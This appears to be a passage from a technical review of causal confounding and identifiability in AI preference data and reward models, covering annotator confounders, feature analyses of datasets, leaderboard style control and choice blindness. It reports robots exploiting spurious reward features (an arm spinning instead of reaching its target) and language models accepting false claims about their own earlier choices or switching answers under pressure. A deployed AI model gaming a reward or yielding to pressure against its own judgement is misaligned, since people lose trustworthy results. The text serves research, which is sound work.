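Even a complete and accurate list of factors isn't enough to identify their effects on labels if the people who judge one kind of comparison differ from the people who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users include medical experts. Experts ask more about niche topics, so they see more answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Expertise is therefore a confounder, because it affects both which answers people compare and which they prefer.

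Suppose experts choose the more technical of two answers 80% of the time and other users choose it 30% of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones. The technical answer then wins 75% of the comparisons on niche questions and 35% of those on everyday questions. A reward model trained without data on who is asking will learn to score technical answers higher on niche questions, although the type of question has no effect on anyone's choice. The 75% figure will remain accurate if the same people keep asking the same questions. But it will be far too high if the chatbot becomes popular with patients who ask niche questions about their own illnesses, because these users choose the technical answer only 30% of the time.

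If the dataset records who is an expert, researchers can analyse experts and other users separately. Unconfoundedness and positivity then need to hold only within each group. Positivity still requires some experts to ask everyday questions and some other users to ask niche ones. Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding even without that record. But the two groups would still disagree, and a single reward model would average over their preferences, as in the earlier results on hidden context.

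*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on how strongly people's backgrounds affect what they ask. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, which the researchers sorted into 22 topics. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, far more than chance would produce. Older people, for example, asked about elections and travel more often than younger people. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Overlap between demographic groups therefore seems fairly good in PRISM, even though unconfoundedness doesn't strictly hold.

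Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, also found a weak link. They asked a large language model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven characteristics of PRISM's participants from their conversations. The model did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. If prompts contain little information about a trait, confounding by that trait can't be very strong, but researchers who didn't record the trait also can't reconstruct it from the text. Expertise and the purpose of a question may well be easier to infer from the text than age or religion, but neither study measured them in this way.

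Dataset designers can weaken the link by supplying the prompts. In Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries, participants started about three quarters of the English conversations with one of 560 prepared prompts, according to Neplenbroek and colleagues. The participants wrote the later turns themselves, so the prepared prompts weaken the link only for the first comparison in those conversations.

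### When purpose and prompt go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of confounding using HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from different sets of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a harmlessness label for a pair from the helpfulness set. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 pairs and varied how often the annotator's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of cases, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

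The experiment compared three kinds of reward model trained on embeddings from Llama-3-8B, all of which used the objective behind each label. The base model received the objective as an extra input. The multihead model computed one shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the objective from the shared representation, and training penalised the representation when the prediction was correct. This was meant to remove information about the type of prompt, for which the objective was a proxy. The table gives each model's accuracy on new pairs where the objective did not match the type of prompt.

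| Objective matched prompt type in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At 80%, the multihead design scored 1.9 points higher than the base model, and the adversarial penalty added another 2.7. At 100%, all three models scored below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the adversarial model scored slightly lower than the other two. On matched pairs, the models scored 64.1%, 67.9% and 68.4%, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

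The last row differs in kind from the others because at 100% the training set contains no mismatched pairs, whereas at 90% it contains about 3,000 and more data would add more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think latent positivity probably fails at 100%, because the two sets of prompts contain such different requests. If it does, no amount of data would show how someone concerned with helpfulness judges the responses to a harmful request, unless we assume that their tastes carry over from other prompts. The labels are also synthetic, so accuracy on mismatched pairs measures agreement with whatever generated them, which limits what we can conclude about people.

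### Factors that rarely separate

The experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following scores described earlier had no confounding, because a formula generated every label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took the responses from UltraFeedback and varied only the correlation between the two score differences in a pair. Each training set had 15,000 pairs. One test set had the same correlation as the training set. The other had a correlation of −0.8 and contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

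Only these conflicting pairs help in learning the weights, because a response that is better on both scores wins whatever the weights are. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of conflicting pairs as 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π when the score differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The second column of the table lists the share this formula gives for each of their training sets.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training (formula) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs only |
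|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated scores, probably because the two differences partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in reward. The correlation accounts for the further drop of 6.7 points, from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a model trained on the unmodified dataset would lose several points.

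Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the problem to limited data rather than a failure of identifiability. By the formula, a training set with a correlation of 0.9 would still contain about 2,200 conflicting pairs, which should be plenty to estimate the ratio of two weights if the scores are known. The reward model didn't have the scores and had to find both qualities in the embeddings, which is likely why it needed more data. The propositions, by contrast, take the map from text to factors as given.

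Real data collection can come closer to truly violating positivity, because the language models that write the candidate responses resemble each other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about which values a response should express. They then sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. Annotators who want such a response usually cannot choose one. Using more models did little to help, since their responses all leaned the same way. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods then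 learned these preferences much better from one model's varied responses than from the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models.

### Reward confusion in simulated tasks

What goes wrong is clearest in simulated robot tasks, where researchers write the true reward themselves and can list its causes. Tien and colleagues gave their reward models both the features that determined the true reward and distractors that did not. Besides the feeding task described earlier, they studied Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target, and a task in which a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. In Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force applied. The distractors include the joint angles and how fast the joints turn.

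The learned reward for Reacher ordered 96.6% of the test pairs correctly. A robot trained on it folded its arm and spun, reaching the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. Fast rotation had been slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot could spin much faster than anything in those data. For itch scratching, the learned reward ordered 92.8% of test pairs correctly, and a robot trained on it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward.

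Removing the distractors greatly improved performance on Reacher but didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant feature. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food instead, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. This is the omitted-factor problem again. The failure came from the reward model, since a robot with the same limited view learned to feed the person when it trained on the true reward. How researchers measure a factor also matters. In the scratching task, having all the relevant features, no distractors and error-free labels wasn't enough, and success improved sharply only after the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

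Tien and colleagues trained on up to 52,326 comparisons, but these were all the possible pairs of just 324 recorded movements. Success at the feeding task rose from 6% with 780 comparisons of 40 movements to 60% with the full set, so limited data caused at least part of the failure. Performance on the scratching task hardly improved. In a simulated running task, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, training on the larger datasets produced a reward that roughly agreed with the true one.

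Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found similar failures in six small grid worlds. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents that know the way stop only at the goal, so still water predicts success. A reward model that relies on the water will also reward an agent for standing still anywhere. In one version, with lava in the way, standard training gave an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues report that the results depended mainly on how many runs learned the wrong feature. Their own method, which picks the most informative movements and sorts them into a single ranking, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. They describe the statistical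 evidence for an improvement across the tasks as not particularly strong.

In both of these studies, the misleading feature could vary independently of the true cause. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, prevented this during training. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often standard Bradley-Terry models, trained separately for each task, still gave the higher reward to the correct movement.

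| Task | Input: numerical description of the scene | Input: camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 54% | 17% |
| Push | 99% | 61% |
| Place | 83% | 46% |
| Pull | 87% | 5% |

With the original colours, all of these models scored at least 83%. Size and colour explain the training labels equally well, so the result after the swap depends on how the input presents them, as expected from the algebra in the previous section. When the standard model was trained on two tasks together with the numerical input, raising the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped.

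Training one model on all four tasks raised average accuracy with camera images from 32% to 71%. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two. Hwang and colleagues then labeled each comparison with the reason that the preferred cube was larger, and trained the model to explain the choice through that reason. Both versions of this method averaged 98.5% accuracy. The reasons were synthetic and always named the true cause, so this result is an upper limit on what explanations from real annotators could achieve.

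## Feature analyses of real preference data and annotators' stated reasons

Most preference datasets contain only texts and choices, with no scores for truthfulness and no record of what mattered to the annotator. Researchers can have a language model propose the missing factors, or they can ask the annotators for their reasons. Either method gives them a readable list, but they still have to test whether anything on it affected the choices.

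### Finding features in pairs of responses

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract features from the text of each pair of responses. They compute an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response and subtract one embedding from the other. The individual numbers in the difference have no clear meaning, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. It compresses each difference into 32 features, about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

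In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with extreme values of a feature and describes what separates the responses, such as the use of emojis. A smaller model then judges which response better fits this description in 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed this test. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so many descriptions fit their features loosely.

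The third step is a logistic regression, fitted separately for each feature:

log-odds of choosing A = α + βz + γℓ

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(β). Movva and colleagues also report the average change in predicted win rate when a response has more of the feature rather than less, with the length difference held constant.

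They analysed seven datasets: votes from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness might dominate those labels, and embeddings probably don't capture it. The table lists some of the features they found.

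| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
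| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same features. Some effects changed sign between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. The voters may have different tastes, but the prompts and the jokes also differ, and the regression cannot separate these explanations.

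Movva and colleagues measured predictive power by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair in which A won above a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, a model using the 32 features scored 0.672, and a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. The features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. These figures measure prediction, not how much of what causes the labels the features explain.

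### What the coefficients mean

Each regression contains only one feature and length, so β also includes the effect of everything else that tends to come with that feature. Movva and colleagues state in a footnote that they cannot be sure the features causally affect preferences.

The sustainability result shows why. Three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34-point drop. The examples suggest that the sustainability advice lost because it wasn't relevant to the prompt. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, for instance, the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A single language model wrote the candidate responses under an instruction to express diverse values, which probably explains why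 sustainability came up when nobody had asked about it. These features can't represent relevance directly because the embeddings cover only the responses. A reward model could also miss relevance and give low scores to sustainability advice even when a user wants it.

The coefficient on refusals may partly reflect which model wrote the response. Newer, generally better models seem to refuse less often on Chatbot Arena. If so, refusals often lost to responses from stronger models, and some of the 31 points may reflect how good those responses were. Adding each model's identity to the regression would reduce this problem.

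Chatbot Arena voters favoured responses that included sexual content. Movva and colleagues tested whether this was only because voters disliked refusals. The effect remained when they controlled for refusal, and also when they dropped the 8.8% of pairs in which either response explicitly refused. These checks make refusal an unlikely explanation, but the responses with sexual content could still have been better written or closer to the request.

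The researchers put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 remained statistically significant. The features are therefore not just duplicates of one another, though an omitted factor could still bias any of their coefficients. Even an unbiased β would depend on the dataset, because it measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a feature, and that change is larger where responses vary more on it.

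### Changing the labels that a feature identifies

In one experiment, Movva and colleagues selected the Chatbot Arena pairs with the most extreme values on the refusal feature, where one response typically refused a harmful request and the other complied. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the modified data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly.

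Because the researchers changed the labels themselves, this is good evidence that the original labels caused the reward model to score refusals poorly. It doesn't show why people voted that way, but developers who consider safe refusal an intended quality can correct the labels without knowing whether voters disliked refusals as such or preferred something else about the alternative.

### Controlling for length and style in model rankings

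Public rankings of language models use a similar regression for a different purpose. Their publishers want to know how strong each model is, so style is something to adjust for. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of A winning = strength of A − strength of B + Σₖ γₖZₖ

Each Z compares the two responses on one feature: length, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. For length, it is the difference divided by the sum, (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which is then normalised. An extra 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore matter more when they double a 20-token answer than when they lengthen a 500-token one. LMSYS reported these coefficients:

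| Style features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, then one standard deviation of extra length raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficient on lists falls by more than two thirds when the regression also includes length. Responses with lists tend to be longer, so a study that measured only formatting would have attributed much of length's association with winning to lists.

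The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place in the 2024 ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and it raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the ranking began to include votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, which the site converts into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The adjustment for screen position is easy to justify, because position is not a property of the response. The adjustment for company is more debatable, because a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly, and users may value that.

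Style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made the Bradley-Terry model without style control the default for its ranking of search tools. Arena now publishes rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. Showdown, a rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

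### When length carries quality

Suppose users care only about how many useful points an answer makes. Each point takes 50 words and adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. Model A makes two more points than model B on average, though the gap varies from prompt to prompt. At the average gap, A wins 73% of the time. But the log-odds also equal 0.01 times the number of extra words, so a regression that includes length fits the votes perfectly while attributing all of A's real advantage to length and rating the two models as equally strong.

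Suppose instead that both models make the same points, that A pads its answers with 100 extra words on average, and that users prefer longer answers for their length alone, by 0.01 per word. This can produce the same lengths and votes as the first case, and therefore the same regression. For developers who don't want to reward padding, the adjusted ranking is right in the second case and wrong in the first. Developers can't tell from the votes and word counts alone which case they are in.

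Controlling for length therefore removes part of quality whenever responses are longer because they contain something valuable. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step explanations for reasoning questions, which may make an answer both longer and better. For this reason, it describes its analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Without the control, however, padding counts as strength. If a model's rank is similar in both versions of Arena's table, the choice matters little for that model, at least for the measured style features. If its rank changes a lot, someone has to check whether the extra words are valuable or padding.

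The same caution applies to Movva and colleagues' results, which all hold length constant. A feature such as giving concrete details may win votes partly by making a response longer, and its coefficient excludes that part of the effect.

### Asking annotators about features

Annotators' stated reasons could separate the effects of factors that always occur together, but only if those reasons are accurate. In the earlier example where the correct response is always longer, the labels determine only the sum of the weights on correctness and length. If the annotators say they ignored length, researchers who trust them can set its weight to zero and obtain a unique answer. That answer is wrong in this example because the annotators do respond to length.

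Peng and colleagues proposed a structured version of this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024). As Hwang and colleagues describe the method, people say which features are relevant to the task and then compare the two items on each relevant feature. An annotator can judge which answer is more accurate by examining the answers, but to say that accuracy is what matters, they must report on their own judgement, and they could get that wrong even if their comparison is right. The method also needs a list of features designed in advance, and Hwang and colleagues note that its demonstrations covered only limited settings such as simple linear rewards.

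### Written reasons as directions in an embedding

ReCouPLe, the method behind Hwang and colleagues' results with the coloured cubes, accepts reasons in ordinary language. A fixed language model turns a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns each robot movement into a vector φ, which ReCouPLe splits into two parts:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is the dot product of φ with an embedding of the task description, so it is the sum of two parts. The first lies along the direction of the reason, and the second is everything at right angles to it.

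For example, with ψ = (1, 0) and a task vector of (1, 1), a preferred movement with φ = (3, 2) and another with φ = (1, 4) both have a total reward of 5. Their rewards along the reason are 3 and 1. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to this part, where the gap of 2 gives the preferred movement an 88% chance of being chosen. The remaining rewards are 2 and 4. In the stricter version, the loss includes the square of their difference, so training pushes the two rewards together and the stated reason has to account for the whole preference. A looser version only encourages the gap along the reason to exceed the gap in the remainder. Both versions also limit how much of the total reward can lie along the reason.

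Within a single task, these losses allow the encoder to represent colour along the "larger" direction. Training on several tasks with the same reason but different colours helps, because only size can then fit a shared direction in all of them. The table shows how often models trained on two such tasks ranked movements correctly after the researchers swapped the colours. The model in the second row uses reasons in an additional training objective, adapted from Peng and colleagues' method, but doesn't split the reward.

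| Training method | Pick up, numerical input | Place, numerical input | Pick up, images | Push, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Reasons as an extra objective | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% | 43% | 93% |

The stricter version gained most, which makes sense because a single reason explained every choice in that experiment. Its advantage was less consistent with four tasks and numerical input, where it raised accuracy on picking up from 71% to 77% but lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%. Reasons for a quarter of the comparisons were almost as useful as reasons for all of them, with accuracy of 78% instead of 82% on picking up in the two-task experiment.

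The synthetic reasons in the cube tasks always named the true cause. In another set of tasks, Hwang and colleagues drew each reason at random, favouring the components of the true reward that contributed most to the preference. Real annotators might give a reason that had little influence on their choice. ReCouPLe would still train the model to explain the choice through that reason, and the stricter version would discourage the model from representing the real cause anywhere else.

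### How well people report their reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can observe the causes of their own choices. The classic source is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one of their studies, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the pairs.

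In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested such explanations by asking people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handing them the other face and asking why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. This is called choice blindness. Wu reports that in later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

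Wu ran the same kind of experiment on AI preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. In four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

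In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this second response for "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

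The experiment is better evidence about reasons than about labels, although Wu concludes that the preference signal itself is unstable. The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary labelling system would have recorded the original choice correctly. But a dataset of written reasons would have included justifications for the response people had not chosen, and these were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time.

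Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Nine people who had not objected to any swap during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also referred to content from the response the person had really chosen, so participants did not always forget their original choice. Politeness and forgetting can both produce a false explanation, so developers who train on the reasons would be misled either way. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. People might notice more swaps when one response is clearly better.

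The reasons people give for their real choices may still be true even if they fail to notice a swap, and some evidence suggests that these reasons contain useful information. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with the features that their autoencoder had found without using the explanations. The explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. However, a feature is active when the two responses differ in it, and a person who made up a reason afterwards would also point to a visible difference. The result is therefore stronger evidence that annotators notice these features than that the features decided their choices.

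A stronger test would compare what individual annotators say with what they choose. Most annotators in Community Alignment favour lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. If people who say they like paragraphs also choose them more often on new prompts, what they say is evidence of their tastes.

Using language models as annotators wouldn't remove the problem. Wu also told 15 models, all older than the current leaders, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could detect the error by rereading their earlier answers. When the earlier answer contained no reasoning, only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the median model switched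 91% of the time.

Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. This turns a stated reason into a prediction that researchers can check, though it doesn't give annotators any better access to their own minds. If someone says that length doesn't matter and then keeps choosing the longer of two otherwise similar answers, researchers can see that the stated criterion is incomplete.

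## Theorems that use several environments

Researchers can learn about hidden factors by comparing environments, as well as by asking annotators for their reasons. The theorems assume that the environments share a mixing function and differ in only some of the other mechanisms.

### How a second pool separates two factors

In the earlier rotation example, accuracy z₁ and length z₂ were independent and normally distributed, and a rival account based on concision and thoroughness explained the texts and labels equally well. Suppose that a second system writes responses that are one standard deviation longer on average but just as accurate. For any text x, we can compare how common it is in the two pools:

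p_new(x) / p_old(x) = exp( −(z₂ − 1)²/2 ) / exp( −z₂²/2 ) = exp( z₂ − 1/2 )

The terms for accuracy cancel because accuracy has the same distribution in both pools. Each density also contains a term for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes the space near x. This term cancels because the function is the same in both pools, which leaves only the terms for length. A researcher who could estimate both densities could take the logarithm of their ratio, add 1/2 and obtain the length of every text without measuring it.

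In the rival account, the second system lowers average concision by 0.71 and raises average thoroughness by 0.71. Researchers can reject this account if they know that only one factor changed, but they can't learn that from the texts.

The second pool helps less in identifying accuracy. If factors can influence one another, "accuracy plus half of length" could replace accuracy, because only length's own mechanism has changed in that account too. Most of the theorems therefore require changes to every factor.

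### A proof for perfect interventions

von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a general result for any number of factors, with almost no restriction on how the factors influence one another or on the mixing function, provided it is smooth and invertible. The result requires two different perfect interventions on each factor. For length, a developer could draw a random word target for each response, regardless of the prompt, with targets averaging 150 words in one pool and 250 in another. Researchers must know that these two pools target the same factor, but they don't need to know which factor it is.

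The proof is short for two factors. Let V₁ be accuracy and V₂ length, and suppose that a rival account with factors Z₁ and Z₂ also fits every pool. Both accounts have invertible mixing functions, so every text corresponds to one pair of true values and one pair of rival values. A smooth function ψ therefore converts the rival factors into the true ones. Because neither account changes its mixing function between pools, ψ is the same in all of them. In each pool, the density q of the rival factors and the density p of the true ones satisfy

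q(z) = p(ψ(z)) · |det J(z)|

where |det J(z)| measures how much ψ stretches small volumes near z.

Now take the two pools with interventions on length, and let a and b be the densities of length in them. The interventions are perfect, so neither density depends on accuracy. Accuracy has the same mechanism in both pools, so dividing one pool's equation by the other's removes it, along with the stretching term. The rival account must also explain the difference through perfect interventions on a single factor, say Z₂, with densities a* and b*. This leaves

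a*(z₂) / b*(z₂) = a(V₂) / b(V₂), where V₂ = ψ₂(z₁, z₂)

The left side doesn't depend on z₁, so its derivative with respect to z₁ is zero. The derivative of the right side must then be zero as well:

0 = (a/b)′(V₂) · ∂ψ₂/∂z₁

The theorem assumes that the two interventions differ enough for the slope of a/b never to be zero. Therefore ∂ψ₂/∂z₁ = 0, so length depends only on Z₂, and Z₂ is length on another scale. The same argument, applied to the two pools with interventions on accuracy, shows that accuracy also depends on a single rival factor. This factor must be Z₁, because ψ would not be invertible if accuracy and length both depended only on Z₂.

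The theorem assumes faithfulness, which means that influences never cancel so exactly that connected factors look independent. Under this assumption, the two accounts must also have the same arrows between factors. Suppose accuracy affects length, but the rival account has no such arrow, or has it pointing the other way. Z₁ and Z₂ would then be independent in the pools with interventions on accuracy. Accuracy and length would be independent there too, since they are the same factors on other scales, and this would violate faithfulness.

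The theorem requires the slope of a/b to be nonzero everywhere. It doesn't apply if the two length interventions have the same mean but different spreads, because the slope is then zero at the mean. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows the slope to be zero at isolated points. It also shows that if researchers add a pool without interventions, they don't have to know which pools share a target, and the proof no longer needs faithfulness. For five factors, this makes 11 pools instead of 10.

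von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that no data from interventions can settle the order of the factors or their scales. The recovered factors have no names either, so someone still has to read the texts and work out that one of them is length.

### What soft interventions leave mixed

Soft interventions are easier to carry out than perfect ones, but they identify less. Suppose that accuracy affects length, so that in pool e

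length = aₑ · accuracy + noise

and the pools differ only in aₑ or in the noise. For any number c, define a new factor, length* = length + c · accuracy. Then

length* = (aₑ + c) · accuracy + noise

This equation has the same form, and again only this one mechanism differs between the pools. Soft interventions therefore can't distinguish length from length*, however many there are. A perfect intervention could, because it would make length, but not length*, independent of accuracy.

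This ambiguity affects conclusions about the labels. If length* = length + c · accuracy, the reward 2.02 · accuracy + 0.92 · length can also be written as (2.02 − 0.92c) · accuracy + 0.92 · length*. The weight on accuracy falls to 1.10 when c = 1 and to about zero when c = 2.2. At c = 2.2, an account in which annotators respond only to length* fits all the pools.

In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis prove that a factor can remain mixed with exactly those direct causes that also directly affect everything the factor affects. They call these causes the factor's surrounding set. In the example, accuracy belongs to the surrounding set of length because length affects no other factor. If length also determined the number of headings, and accuracy didn't affect headings directly, length would be identifiable up to scale. The graph of influences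 is identifiable in either case.

Jin and Syrgkanis also show that if the mixing and all the influences are linear, having as many environments as factors can be enough, even if every mechanism changes at once. The weights must vary sufficiently between environments, and at most one factor can have normally distributed noise. In simulations with 5 to 10 factors, their algorithm recovered the correct graph in about 80% of cases. If each environment changes only one mechanism, the number of environments required can grow with the square of the number of factors.

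### Changing several factors at once

The theorems above for perfect interventions assume that each intervention targets a single factor, but two language models are likely to differ in accuracy, length and tone at once.

*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) studies environments that hold several factors constant. Suppose one pool fixes accuracy and length, another fixes accuracy and politeness, and a third fixes length and politeness. Only one true factor varies in each pool. If we replace the factors with three mixtures of them, all three usually vary in every pool. The method therefore searches for combinations that stay constant in as many pools as possible. It requires the mixing to be linear, and for any two factors, some pool must fix the first while leaving the second free. With well-chosen interventions,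 2⌈log₂ d⌉ pools can be enough for d factors, or 14 for 100 factors.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reach a similar number and also bound the error with limited data. They assume that the mixing and the influences among factors are linear, and that each intervention removes all variation from the factors it targets. Researchers don't need to know which factors those are. When a factor stops varying, the data lose one direction of variation, so the direction for accuracy is the only one present in every pool where accuracy varies. Their method needs only covariances, and the error in the estimated mixing shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. To recover the influences among the factors, they also need a pool without interventions, observed at two noise levels whose ratio differs from factor to factor.

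*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the weakest assumptions about what changes between environments. Interventions can be soft, affect several factors at once and have unknown targets. Ng and colleagues also criticise theorems that require researchers to know which environments share a target. They prove that, for interventions on single factors, knowing this is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the factors' names, so these theorems require a lot of knowledge about unobserved factors.

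Their own theorem allows any smooth, invertible mixing function, but requires nonlinear influences and normally distributed noise. It also needs many environments. With n factors, E links between them, T triangles of linked factors and S factors that affect no others, the number is at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

where links also include pairs of factors with a common effect. Two linked factors need 8 environments, and five factors that are all linked need 54.

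| Result | Influences and mixing | Changes between pools | Pools for d factors | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Both general | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | 2d | Order and scale |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Both general | Two perfect interventions per factor, pairs unknown | 2d + 1 | Order and scale |
| Jin and Syrgkanis, general case | Both general | Soft interventions on one factor at a time, grouped by target | Several per factor | Mixing with the surrounding set |
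| Jin and Syrgkanis, linear case | Both linear, noise mostly non-normal | Any sufficiently varied changes | d | Mixing with the surrounding set |
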